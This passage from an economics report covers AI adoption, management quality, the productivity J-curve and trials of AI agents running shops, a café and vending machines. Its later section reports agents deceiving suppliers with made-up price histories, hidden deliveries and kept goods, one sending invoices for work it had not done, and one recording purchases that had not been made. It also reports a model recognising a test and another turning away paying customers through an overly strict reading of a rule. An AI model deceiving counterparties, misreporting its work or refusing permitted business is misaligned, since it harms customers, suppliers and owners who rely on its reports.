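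Bick and colleagues used the standard Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to see how much this matters for the transatlantic gap. The method estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use among Americans, then calculates how much of the gap comes from Europeans having less of that characteristic. For example, suppose large firms employ 50% of American workers and 30% of Italian workers, and Americans in large firms are 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in smaller firms. Firm size would then explain 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points of the gap.

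Demographics, occupation, industry and firm size explain 55% of the gap on average, but the share varies a good deal between countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, notes that Sweden would nearly match the American adoption rate if it had the American mix of workers and firms, while much of the gap in Germany, France and Italy would remain.

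Together, employers' encouragement and the other characteristics explain more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries, and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the whole gap, or nearly 9 points. (It would be about 4 points if the 80% applied only to what the other characteristics leave unexplained.) This 80% overlaps with the 55% that the other characteristics explain, presumably because the kinds of firm that are more common in America are also more likely to encourage AI use.

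The decomposition would give the same result whether encouragement leads to AI use or follows it, and workers who use AI every day are also more likely to remember being encouraged to use it. There is some evidence that employers' encouragement leads to use, because Americans' lead over Europeans appears only in larger workplaces, which usually have a layer of management to set a policy. In workplaces with fewer than ten people, Americans are not consistently ahead.

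### Time saved and productivity

The same surveys asked AI users how many extra hours they would have needed last week without AI. American users estimated that it saved them 6.1% of their hours on average. Since 37.1% of American workers had used AI that week, the saving comes to 2.3% of all American work hours, compared with 1.4% in the European countries. If workers turned all the saved time into output, AI would have widened the productivity gap between the US and those countries by about 0.9 percentage points.

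Industry statistics give a much larger figure. Between 2019 and 2025, productivity grew 3.7 points more, relative to earlier trends, in American industries where AI use among workers was 10 points higher. Applying that ratio to the 11-point gap in use implies that American productivity gained about 4.1 points on Europe's.

An estimate more than four times what workers reported is hard to attribute to AI alone, especially as the period began three years before ChatGPT. Industries that use a lot of AI, such as information, probably did well for other reasons too. A check on European data gives stronger evidence that AI played a part. Industries' AI use in 2025 did not predict their productivity growth in 2015–2019, before the recent advances, but did predict it in 2022–2024. Bick and colleagues say they have not established causality. They also don't compare the gains of well-managed and badly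 managed firms, which is the comparison needed to tell whether AI complements good management or substitutes for it.

### British firms from 2020 to 2023

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linked British firms' management scores in 2020 to their use of AI in 2023. Measuring management first reduces the risk that AI had improved the scores. But nobody asked these firms about AI in 2020, and a few may already have been using it.

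Better-managed firms were somewhat more likely to adopt AI, but management quality explains little of which firms did. The main sample has 1,292 firms that either used AI or said it applied to their business but had not tried it. Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, one with a 2020 management score 0.1 higher was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI three years later. This is a modest effect, since around three in ten firms in the sample used AI. The full statistical model explains only about 2% of the variation in adoption, and the average 2020 score was 0.61 among AI users and 0.59 among the others.

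As a check, the researchers matched firms on their estimated likelihood of having an above-median management score, given their size, age, industry, region and productivity. They then compared AI use in firms that did have a high score with AI use in similar firms that did not. Across four versions of the method, AI use was 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the high-scoring firms, from a base of about 28%. Matching can only account for characteristics the researchers measured. They did not match on the share of graduates in the workforce or the owner's interest in new technology, either of which might lead a firm both to score higher on management and to adopt AI sooner.

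Coyle and colleagues' most striking claim is that management predicts AI use in a way that it does not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. This depends heavily on which firms they count. The main results leave out every firm that called a technology "not applicable", which half of firms did for AI. An appendix puts those firms back in:

| Technology | Extra chance of use per 0.1 of management score, leaving out "not applicable" | The same, counting "not applicable" as non-use |
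|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Cloud computing | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Specialised software | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Specialised equipment | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Robots | −0.2 points | 0.7 points |

In the last column, management quality predicts the adoption of software and cloud computing at least as well as it predicts the adoption of AI. Only robots still look clearly different. The researchers leave out firms that answered "not applicable" because a firm with no use for a technology isn't choosing against it. But that answer is the respondent's opinion, and badly run firms may be quicker to give it. Most firms that consider specialised software relevant already have it, so leaving out the other firms removes nearly all the variation that management could explain. The safer reading is that well-managed firms adopt most new technology, including AI,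 sooner.

The claim that monitoring matters most is also uncertain. Tracking performance indicators and setting targets in 2020 both predicted AI use, while routines for fixing problems and practices for promotion and training did not reliably predict it. When the researchers controlled for how much data analysis a firm did, the estimate for performance indicators fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for targets held up. When they used management scores from 2023 instead of 2020, routines for fixing problems became the strongest predictor.

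There is also some tension with the survey of workers, in which rewards and promotion were associated with much higher AI use. But the two studies measure different things, since an employee can use a chatbot without the firm using AI in its processes. Targets and records probably matter more for adoption by firms, because software can't warn a shop assistant after her third late start unless someone has set a rule and recorded when she arrived.

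Among firms with several sites, those where only headquarters decided on new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting where AI would help, but firms that let their sites decide may differ in many other ways.

### Two precedents from computing

Evidence on earlier computers covers gains as well as adoption, and it favours the complement view. *Americans do IT better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that American multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals did. Workplaces got more from their computers after American firms took them over, but not after other multinationals did. The workplaces stayed in Europe, so American customers and law can't explain the change. Bloom and colleagues attribute most of the advantage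 to tougher "people management", meaning how firms hire, reward, promote and dismiss staff.

American police forces provide a second case. In Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, the economist Luis Garicano describes his study with Paul Heaton, which covered nearly all the country's police departments from 1987 to 2003. Many departments bought computers in those years, and some also adopted CompStat, a New York system in which staff map every crime and senior officers hold meetings where local commanders must answer for the results. The share of crimes solved was 3.2 percentage points higher in departments that combined computers with the full system, while those that bought computers without it saw no improvement.

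The management idea came before the software, as Jack Maple, the transit police lieutenant behind CompStat, had earlier tracked crimes in crayon on maps covering 55 feet of wall. Departments willing to adopt the whole system may have had more determined chiefs, who would have solved more crimes anyway, so the 3.2 points may overstate the combination's effect.

Police departments without CompStat still bought computers, and would have counted as adopters in any survey. If AI follows this pattern, badly run firms could catch up in adoption but still benefit less from it. A forecast of AI's economic effect based on adoption rates would then be too high.

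### Workers' skills and managers' own use

Across the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, workers with a university degree were 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than those without. The researchers also reviewed eight studies in which AI raised productivity, by 31% on average. In all but one, less skilled or less experienced workers tended to gain more. So the workers who use AI most may not be the ones who would benefit most.

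Those studies mostly cover well-defined tasks, such as answering customers or writing code. Running a business requires more judgement about which suggestions to follow. In the Kenyan trial, weaker owners did worse with AI advice, while stronger ones appeared to do better. AI may therefore make up for a manager's lack of skill in drafting a warning letter, but help skilled managers more in deciding whether to send it.

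Managers are fairly heavy users of AI. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 American employees in a panel run by the polling company Gallup, where Makridis works. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI several times a week, compared with just over 20% of staff who manage nobody. In OpenAI's records, however, managers send fewer messages than their colleagues. Both findings could be true if leaders use AI on many days but only briefly.

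Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 points more likely to use AI several times a week. The best predictor of whether they saw a clear strategy was how much useful feedback they got at work. Makridis takes this to suggest that people infer the strategy from how their managers behave. Gallup reports that 33% of workers who strongly agreed that their manager champions AI said AI had transformed how their organisation works, compared with 4% of other workers.

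These comparisons again rely on one person's account of both the manager and the AI, which Makridis shows can be misleading. When he compared different people, frequent AI use went with greater engagement at work if the employer had a clear strategy, and the strategy made a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. When he followed the same people over time, the difference shrank to 0.06. About 70% of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between people or from general trends, rather than from changes in each person's circumstances. The 27-point figure and Bick and colleagues' figures for encouragement could shrink in the same way.

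### Hiring people who know AI

A firm that lacks AI skills can hire people who have them. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 listed American companies hired their AI specialists from. Companies that hired them from firms with twice the share of AI staff sold about 0.35% more with the same inputs.

This gain appeared to come from hiring out of "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management, and to a lesser extent from firms that run many experiments. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists there learn how to fit AI to a business as well as how to build it. But their measure of flatness mostly reflects size. It divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, and counts at most 12 levels. A company with 60,000 staff and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 staff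 and three levels scores 20. The result may therefore just mean that companies gain from hiring people who have worked at very large ones.

Better companies may also attract better recruits. The researchers tried to account for this by using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce noncompete agreements, which affect hiring but should not affect sales directly. The results support the direction of the effect, but the estimates grew so much that the researchers declined to interpret their size.

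Whatever the exact effect, hiring specialists is unlikely to spread AI to most firms. Specialists made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, and more than a third of these listed companies hired none from another firm in 14 years. The gift shop will never hire one, so it will depend on software that needs no specialist and an owner who sees a use for it.

### Will the early pattern last?

Coyle and colleagues warn that their results describe the first phase of a new technology and may change as the tools mature. Using AI already seems to take less skill than it did. Bick and colleagues found that training did not predict AI use among workers in 2026 once they controlled for encouragement and tools.

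Cloud computing gives some idea of how much management quality may matter once AI is widespread. It had been on sale for two decades by 2023, and well-managed British firms were still more likely to use it. Each extra 0.1 of management score was associated with a 3-point higher rate of cloud use, but that difference was small relative to the overall rate of more than 80%. For AI, the difference was 2.1 points, nearly a fifth of its adoption rate of about 11%. Both rates are shares of all firms, including those that said the technology was not applicable to them.

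Gaps in AI use are widening for now. Between 2021 and 2025, the standard deviation of adoption rates across European countries doubled from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points. This does not prove that the leaders have a lasting advantage, because when adoption follows an S-shaped curve, a group that starts earlier pulls away at first even if every group ends up at the same level. Average adoption in the European Union also rose from 8% to 20% over the period, so the spread narrowed slightly relative to the average.

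The British figures of 2% and 20% can be turned into a rough delay. Suppose that both groups of firms follow the same S-curve towards full adoption, and that both move along it at the pace of the European average between 2023 and 2025, which also went from 8% to 20%. The worst-managed tenth would then be just under five years behind the best:

| End of year | Best-managed tenth using AI | Worst-managed tenth using AI | Gap |
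|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (actual) | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 2026 | 55% | 9% | 46 points |
| 2028 | 78% | 22% | 56 points |
| 2033 | 98% | 80% | 18 points |

In this example the gap triples before it closes, so a gap that widens over the next two years could turn out to be either temporary or permanent. The example also assumes that every firm eventually adopts, but some of the worst-managed firms may never do so. Part of the delay is due to differences in firm size and industry rather than management.

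The delay is in using AI at all, and deeper uses probably take longer to reach badly run firms. Makridis found that most of the growth in frequent use since 2024 had come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from people trying AI for the first time. A firm needs almost nothing to ask a chatbot for advice, but to let software set targets and send warnings it needs records that the worst-managed firms don't keep. Management quality is therefore likely to matter for longer in these deeper uses, unless the software can create the records itself.

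## Why do the gains arrive years after adoption?

While a firm creates the records required for these deeper uses, it can look less productive than it did before adopting AI. In this pattern, called the productivity J-curve, measured productivity falls after adoption and later rises by more than it fell.

### How an investment can look like a loss

Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after allowing for extra machinery and labour:

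productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that a firm's accounts omit the value of reorganising the business. If ten workers spend a year correcting stock records and writing procedures, the accounts show their wages but not the improvement they have made, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new procedures raise output with no recorded investment to explain the increase, so measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

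Suppose a chain of gift shops has 100 workers, who each produce $100,000 of output a year. The chain decides to have software order its stock and write its rotas. Ten workers stop their usual shop work for two years to correct records, test the software and train their colleagues, and five of them continue for a third year. The software gradually makes shop workers 15% more productive.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Output of each other worker | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per employee, compared with before |
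|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $100,000 | $10.00 million | $0 | |
| 1 | 10 | $100,000 | $9.00 million | $1.0 million | −10% |
| 2 | 10 | $105,000 | $9.45 million | $1.0 million | −5.5% |
| 3 | 5 | $110,000 | $10.45 million | $0.5 million | +4.5% |
| 4 | 0 | $115,000 | $11.50 million | $0 | +15% |
| 5 | 0 | $115,000 | $11.50 million | $0 | +15% |

The chain doesn't make up its lost output until year 4. A researcher who visited at the end of year 2 would conclude that AI had cut productivity by 5.5%. If the accounts had counted the reorganisation as an investment, total output would never have fallen, and growth in year 4 would have been 5% rather than 10%.

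Nothing goes wrong in this example. A real firm can also lose output because the new system disrupts something that used to work, and that kind of loss brings the firm no benefit.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much investment the official statistics miss. Investors often value a company with a lot of software at more than its recorded assets cost, and the researchers treat the premium as the value of the training and procedures that go with the software. After adding this computer-related investment, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so even that estimate may be too high.

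### American manufacturers before ChatGPT

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), produced with the Census Bureau, provides the most detailed evidence on a J-curve inside firms. The study covers about 28,500 factories in 2021 and some 55,000 manufacturing firms, with data on the firms' AI use in 2017 and their performance from 2012 to 2021. The data predate tools like ChatGPT, and the AI studied includes cameras that detect defects and software that forecasts sales or helps schedule maintenance. About 23% of factories used any AI in 2021.

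The team scored how widely each business used AI, then estimated the effect of a score one standard deviation higher in three ways:

| Comparison | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Factories in 2021 with similar size, industry, machinery, computing and management | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Factories in 2021 that used more AI because they had no shortage of AI expertise | 44% lower |

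The 44% figure comes from an attempt to isolate AI's effect on productivity. Firms tend to adopt AI when they expect to gain from it, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters gives a biased estimate. The researchers therefore looked for something that would affect productivity only through AI use. The factor they chose was whether a factory reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle.

Factories that didn't report this obstacle used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less with the same number of workers. If AI caused all of that 6%, then an increase of a full standard deviation, 12 times that difference, would cut output per worker by 54%. Accounting for machinery as well gives the 44%.

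The method multiplies the 6% by 12, so a small error in the 6% would change the result a great deal. One possible source of error is that managers who notice they lack AI expertise may simply be more alert. The team controlled for management practices and education. It also checked two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use, single-factory firms and workshops that make small custom orders, and found no significant productivity gap in either. These checks support the method but can't prove it right.

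McElheran and colleagues say the 44% loss applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These factories were much less likely than average to have most of their information in digital form, so their AI probably had poor data to learn from. For ordinary adopters, a loss of 1% to 2% is more believable. Some of that smaller loss may be due to struggling factories turning to AI, since factories that were less productive in 2019 were, if anything, slightly more likely to be using it in 2021.

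The same method suggests that during the losses, AI use led the factories to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and cut staff. Half-finished goods pile up when one stage of production is not coordinated with the next, so at least part of the loss looks like real disruption rather than an accounting effect.

### Why older firms lost more

Younger firms did better with AI. McElheran and colleagues compared 2012 with 2017, and their equation implies that one standard deviation more AI use raised productivity by about 0.8% at a ten-year-old firm, but lowered it by 2% at a 25-year-old firm and 4% at a 50-year-old one. The effect changes from a gain to a loss at a firm age of about 13 years. The researchers think older firms have more accumulated know-how to lose. Firms trying to grow by entering new markets also lost less.

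Factories at least 25 years old also abandoned structured management practices after adopting AI, and their management scores fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated in two practices: reviewing performance indicators with ordinary workers and making sure workers know the production targets. For instance, managers might stop holding a daily meeting about the figures because software now tracks them, and so no longer hear about problems that only the workers had noticed.

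Published estimates differ on how much of the older factories' loss came from the abandoned practices. McElheran and colleagues put it at about one-third in their April 2025 draft, and MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats that figure. The December 2025 version gives roughly half, because it divides a 32% loss from the abandoned practices by a total loss of 68% to get 47%. But percentage losses compound rather than add, so a 32% loss followed by a further 52% loss comes to about 68%. On a logarithmic scale, where the two parts do add up, the abandoned practices account for 35%, so one-third is the better figure.

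Both fractions are imprecise because they depend on the same method as the 44% and on an estimate from the Indian weaving mills of what management practices are worth. The fall in management scores could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6 standard deviations. Still, the finding is a warning about AI-driven management in particular, because software can take over the visible part of a routine, such as watching the numbers, while the firm loses the conversation that went with it.

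The evidence for a later recovery is weaker than the evidence for the loss. Among firms that survived until 2021, those with AI scores one standard deviation higher in 2017 increased employment by 0.8% more over the next four years, revenue by 0.5% more and sales per worker by 0.3% more. These figures are probably too high because they leave out the firms that closed. A gain of 0.3% is also small compared with the earlier loss of about 2%, so the study doesn't show that the typical adopter had a net gain by 2021.

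### How long electricity took

The economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why the gains from a major technology can take decades to arrive. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, many owners added electric motors but kept the shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines.

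The bigger gains came from putting an electric motor on every machine. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that this allowed lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work. A firm could also alter one department without stopping the rest of the factory. An owner usually needed a new building to get all these benefits, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked.

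Electricity supplied 10% of the power in American factories in 1900, according to Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*. David and Wright put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to use labour more efficiently.

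More recent research suggests that firms themselves adapted faster. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near hydroelectric plants and farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900, and by 1920 their productivity had grown about 10% more. They had also changed their machinery and their mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. Much of the national delay was therefore probably a wait for cheap power.

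### Can AI shorten its own delay?

Firms don't have to wait for AI to reach them, as many did for electricity, because a shop in a small town can buy the same model at the same price as one in San Francisco. Most also don't need a new building to use it. The ten years that well-placed industries took to reorganise around electricity are therefore a better precedent than the several decades the whole country took.

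AI could also do some of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. The gift-shop chain spends 25 worker-years on its reorganisation. Suppose 15 of those go on correcting records, drafting procedures and writing training material, and AI cuts them to three. The total falls to 13, so the early loss is about half as large. AI would probably save less of the other ten worker-years, which go on staff learning the system and managers checking its orders and settling who can overrule it. These proportions are guesses, but they show why faster software need not shorten the delay by the same factor.

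Rapid progress in AI could also lengthen the delay. If a much better model arrives every few months, a firm may start a second reorganisation before the first has produced gains.

### Are the gains late, hidden or just small?

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Asked directly, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their separate estimates of its effects on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, they forecast a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their revenue and employment forecasts imply 1.8%.

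The 1.8% gain that executives perceived in 2025 matches the revenue-based gain they expected for 2026, so the researchers suggest that revenue lags behind real improvements. But the 2026 figure is the same executives' forecast, and the match therefore shows only that they expected a delay. They may also have overestimated their gains in 2025. In the same winter, executives in the four-country survey put the gain at 0.29% over three years, so the answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

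The averages also reflect gains at only a minority of firms, since at least three-quarters had no implied gain in 2025. Better decision-making and management was one of the three most important reasons for investing in AI. Among firms that invested, those that gave this reason great weight reported productivity gains 1.1 percentage points larger than the others, but had no detectable extra gain in revenue per worker. Either the benefits of better management take longer to show up in revenue, or executives perceive benefits that don't exist.

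Hidden investment is unlikely to explain much of the delay at a typical firm, because such firms had invested so little. Among companies with fewer than 500 employees, the median company expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. Most of the AI users in the Census Bureau's data had not reorganised anything.

This also weakens the argument that the gains are merely delayed. A firm that has bought some AI subscriptions but reorganised nothing is not at the bottom of a J-curve and will not see a large gain unless it does more.

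A survey of executives by Baslandze and colleagues implies that AI raised productivity by about 0.5% in 2025 alone, after allowing for extra capital. They cite a prediction by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The two measures differ, since the survey relies on revenue, which can rise because of higher prices. But if the executives are even roughly right, Acemoglu's upper limit is too low.

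The average gain among adopters is a poor measure of AI's eventual effect while many firms are still starting to use it. If a third of adopters were in year 1 of the gift-shop example, a third in year 2 and a third in year 4, their average gain would be about zero, even though each would end up 15% ahead.

The most likely reason gains were small in 2025 is that most firms were using AI lightly. For those firms, a forecast should count the delay from when they start to reorganise, not from when they first subscribe to a chatbot. Past experience suggests that established firms will then take about four to ten years to see a clear gain. Takeovers by better-managed firms took four years to raise revenue, and the manufacturers had not clearly recovered four years after 2017. Young firms, and firms that can hand much of the reorganising to AI, could plausibly see a clear gain in a year or two.

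## Can AI do the managing itself, and what would still stand in its way?

A firm that reorganises around AI still needs people to run it, and their limited time is one reason the change is slow. If AI could also manage the firm, that limit would loosen. AI can now do most parts of a manager's job some of the time, but nearly every AI-run business with published results has lost money. The main exception is a small group of vending machines in the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

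### Vending machines in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

Claudius, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but it brought them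 back within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business did better in its second phase. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone, because Anthropic also gave the agent better tools, such as a stock system that always showed what each item had cost.

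One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. This is a structured management practice, and it probably helped the AI for the same reason it helps people. Firms that already have written procedures may therefore find it easier to hand work to an AI manager.

Claudius still relied on people to deliver goods, stock the shelves, approve purchases and sort out trouble with customers, and an ordinary vending company would have to pay them. The agent was also easy to trick. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of these machines into giving away all its stock.

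Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, as doubting that humans could now run the machine much better. He may be right, but nobody has published a comparison with a human running the same machine, and his company has since begun offering its software to other firms.

### A shop and a café open to the public

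Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, is harder to run because it needs customers who don't work for its owner. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the AI manager, Luna, $100,000, and told it to make a profit. About five months after the shop opened, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter's account quoted on Slashdot. The reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

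In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at the daily routine. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

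Andon Labs blames the limit on how much text the model can process at once, since old orders can drop out of the agent's view.

The café took more than $5,700 in roughly its first month, or around $200 a day. By then it had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-off set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took. If the average customer spends $8, sales have fallen by more than half since the opening weeks, when curiosity probably brought people in.

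These losses are weaker evidence against AI managers than they look. Many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs didn't open a human-managed café for comparison. Andon Market's manager also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026. On the other hand, the AI didn't have to cover rent until its budget ran low, and it got free publicity.

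### What newer models changed

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* reports an average final balance of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $9,619 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies' models have not improved as steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, down from $11,182 for Opus 5. That drop could be chance, since the margin of error on the Opus 5 figure alone is about $2,100.

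Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, came only 12th in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real machine.

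The best test of current models on real customers took place in the week to December 5, 2026. Andon Labs had three models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and email. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the rules, which banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

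| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out ahead by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Ranking businesses by profit over three days rewards this caution, and few human founders would be profitable by then either.

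Claude sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses together would have come within about $70 of breaking even. This estimate excludes the cost of filling the extra orders and the cost of running the model, which can be large. In a similar 72-hour trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on everything else, and earned nothing.

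### The parts of a manager's job

A manager gathers information, sets targets, allocates work, judges and motivates people, negotiates, and answers for the results. AI is probably best at gathering information. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and do research. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

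That is rapid progress, but a manager often needs several tasks done in a row. If each succeeds 72.6% of the time and failures are independent, three in a row will all succeed only 38% of the time. Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six leading models on their own work. None met the standard they expect of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

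AI can easily set targets but has been less good at enforcing them. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a chief executive agent to set goals for Claudius, the agent running the shop, such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite the chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they shared the same weaknesses.

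AI managers allocate work well until there is too much of it. Lichtenberg describes an Andon Labs agent that took orders from about 25 journalists before a conference. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026) reports that Mona told a barista in the Stockholm café to prepare for a nonexistent event with 150 guests. More memory and better record-keeping should fix many of these errors, since ordinary scheduling software has handled far larger workloads for years.

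The trials suggest that AI managers are too soft when judging people. Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training for an employee who kept arriving late, but took no contractual action before Andon Market dismissed the employee. According to Stan, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance rule. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Anthropic suspects that its shopkeeper was generous because models are trained to be helpful, and the same training may explain Luna's patience. A company could correct this with stricter instructions, but the manager might then be too harsh.

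There is very little evidence on whether AI can motivate anyone. In an interview that Slashdot quotes, one of Luna's shop assistants called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also said he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

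The models have gone from being too generous in negotiations to being dishonest. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the September 2026 simulations, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers: Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate deliveries. Some models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. But in the Bottleneck Labs trial, which used real money, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The lab cancelled the invoices. A firm that let an agent bargain freely could lose far more in court than it saved on supplies.

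Taking responsibility for results is the part of management that AI can't do at all. A human manager who breaks the law can lose her job, her savings or her freedom, and knowing this makes her careful. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so whoever put it in charge bears the consequences of its mistakes.

### Software that already manages workers

AI-run shops are rare, but software that performs some management tasks is already common, especially in the United States. In the OECD's survey, managers who used such tools often thought the tools improved their decisions. They also worried that nobody was clearly accountable when the software got something wrong, that they couldn't follow its logic, and that it did too little to protect workers' health.

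Managers' opinions are a poor measure of output, because someone who chose a scheduling program has reason to think well of it. Evidence from American police departments and older factories is more informative. It suggests that monitoring software helps most where someone acts on what it shows and still talks to the staff about it.

Workers can limit the software's control without openly refusing it. Luna's assistant ignored some instructions, and a warehouse worker or a driver can do the same if nobody checks. If software only does the scheduling, workers can still appeal to a human manager. They would lose that option if AI ran the whole unit, so their acceptance of today's tools doesn't show that they would accept an AI boss.

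### Scattered data and unwritten knowledge

Even if AI overcame all these weaknesses, an AI manager would still need to know what is happening in the firm, and many firms keep their records on paper or in several incompatible systems. Paper records were more common among the American factories that lost most from AI.

AI should remove part of this obstacle fairly quickly. An agent that can use a computer the way a person does can copy figures out of an old stock program without a special connection, and it can correct thousands of records cheaply. But someone has to give it access first. Departments guard their data, and a supplier that has won one manufacturer's trust has to start almost from scratch with the next. Some owners also withhold data on purpose. The Indian mill owners accepted months of free consulting and still wouldn't show their accounts. A more capable AI might make such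 owners more secretive, since it would be better at noticing undeclared income.

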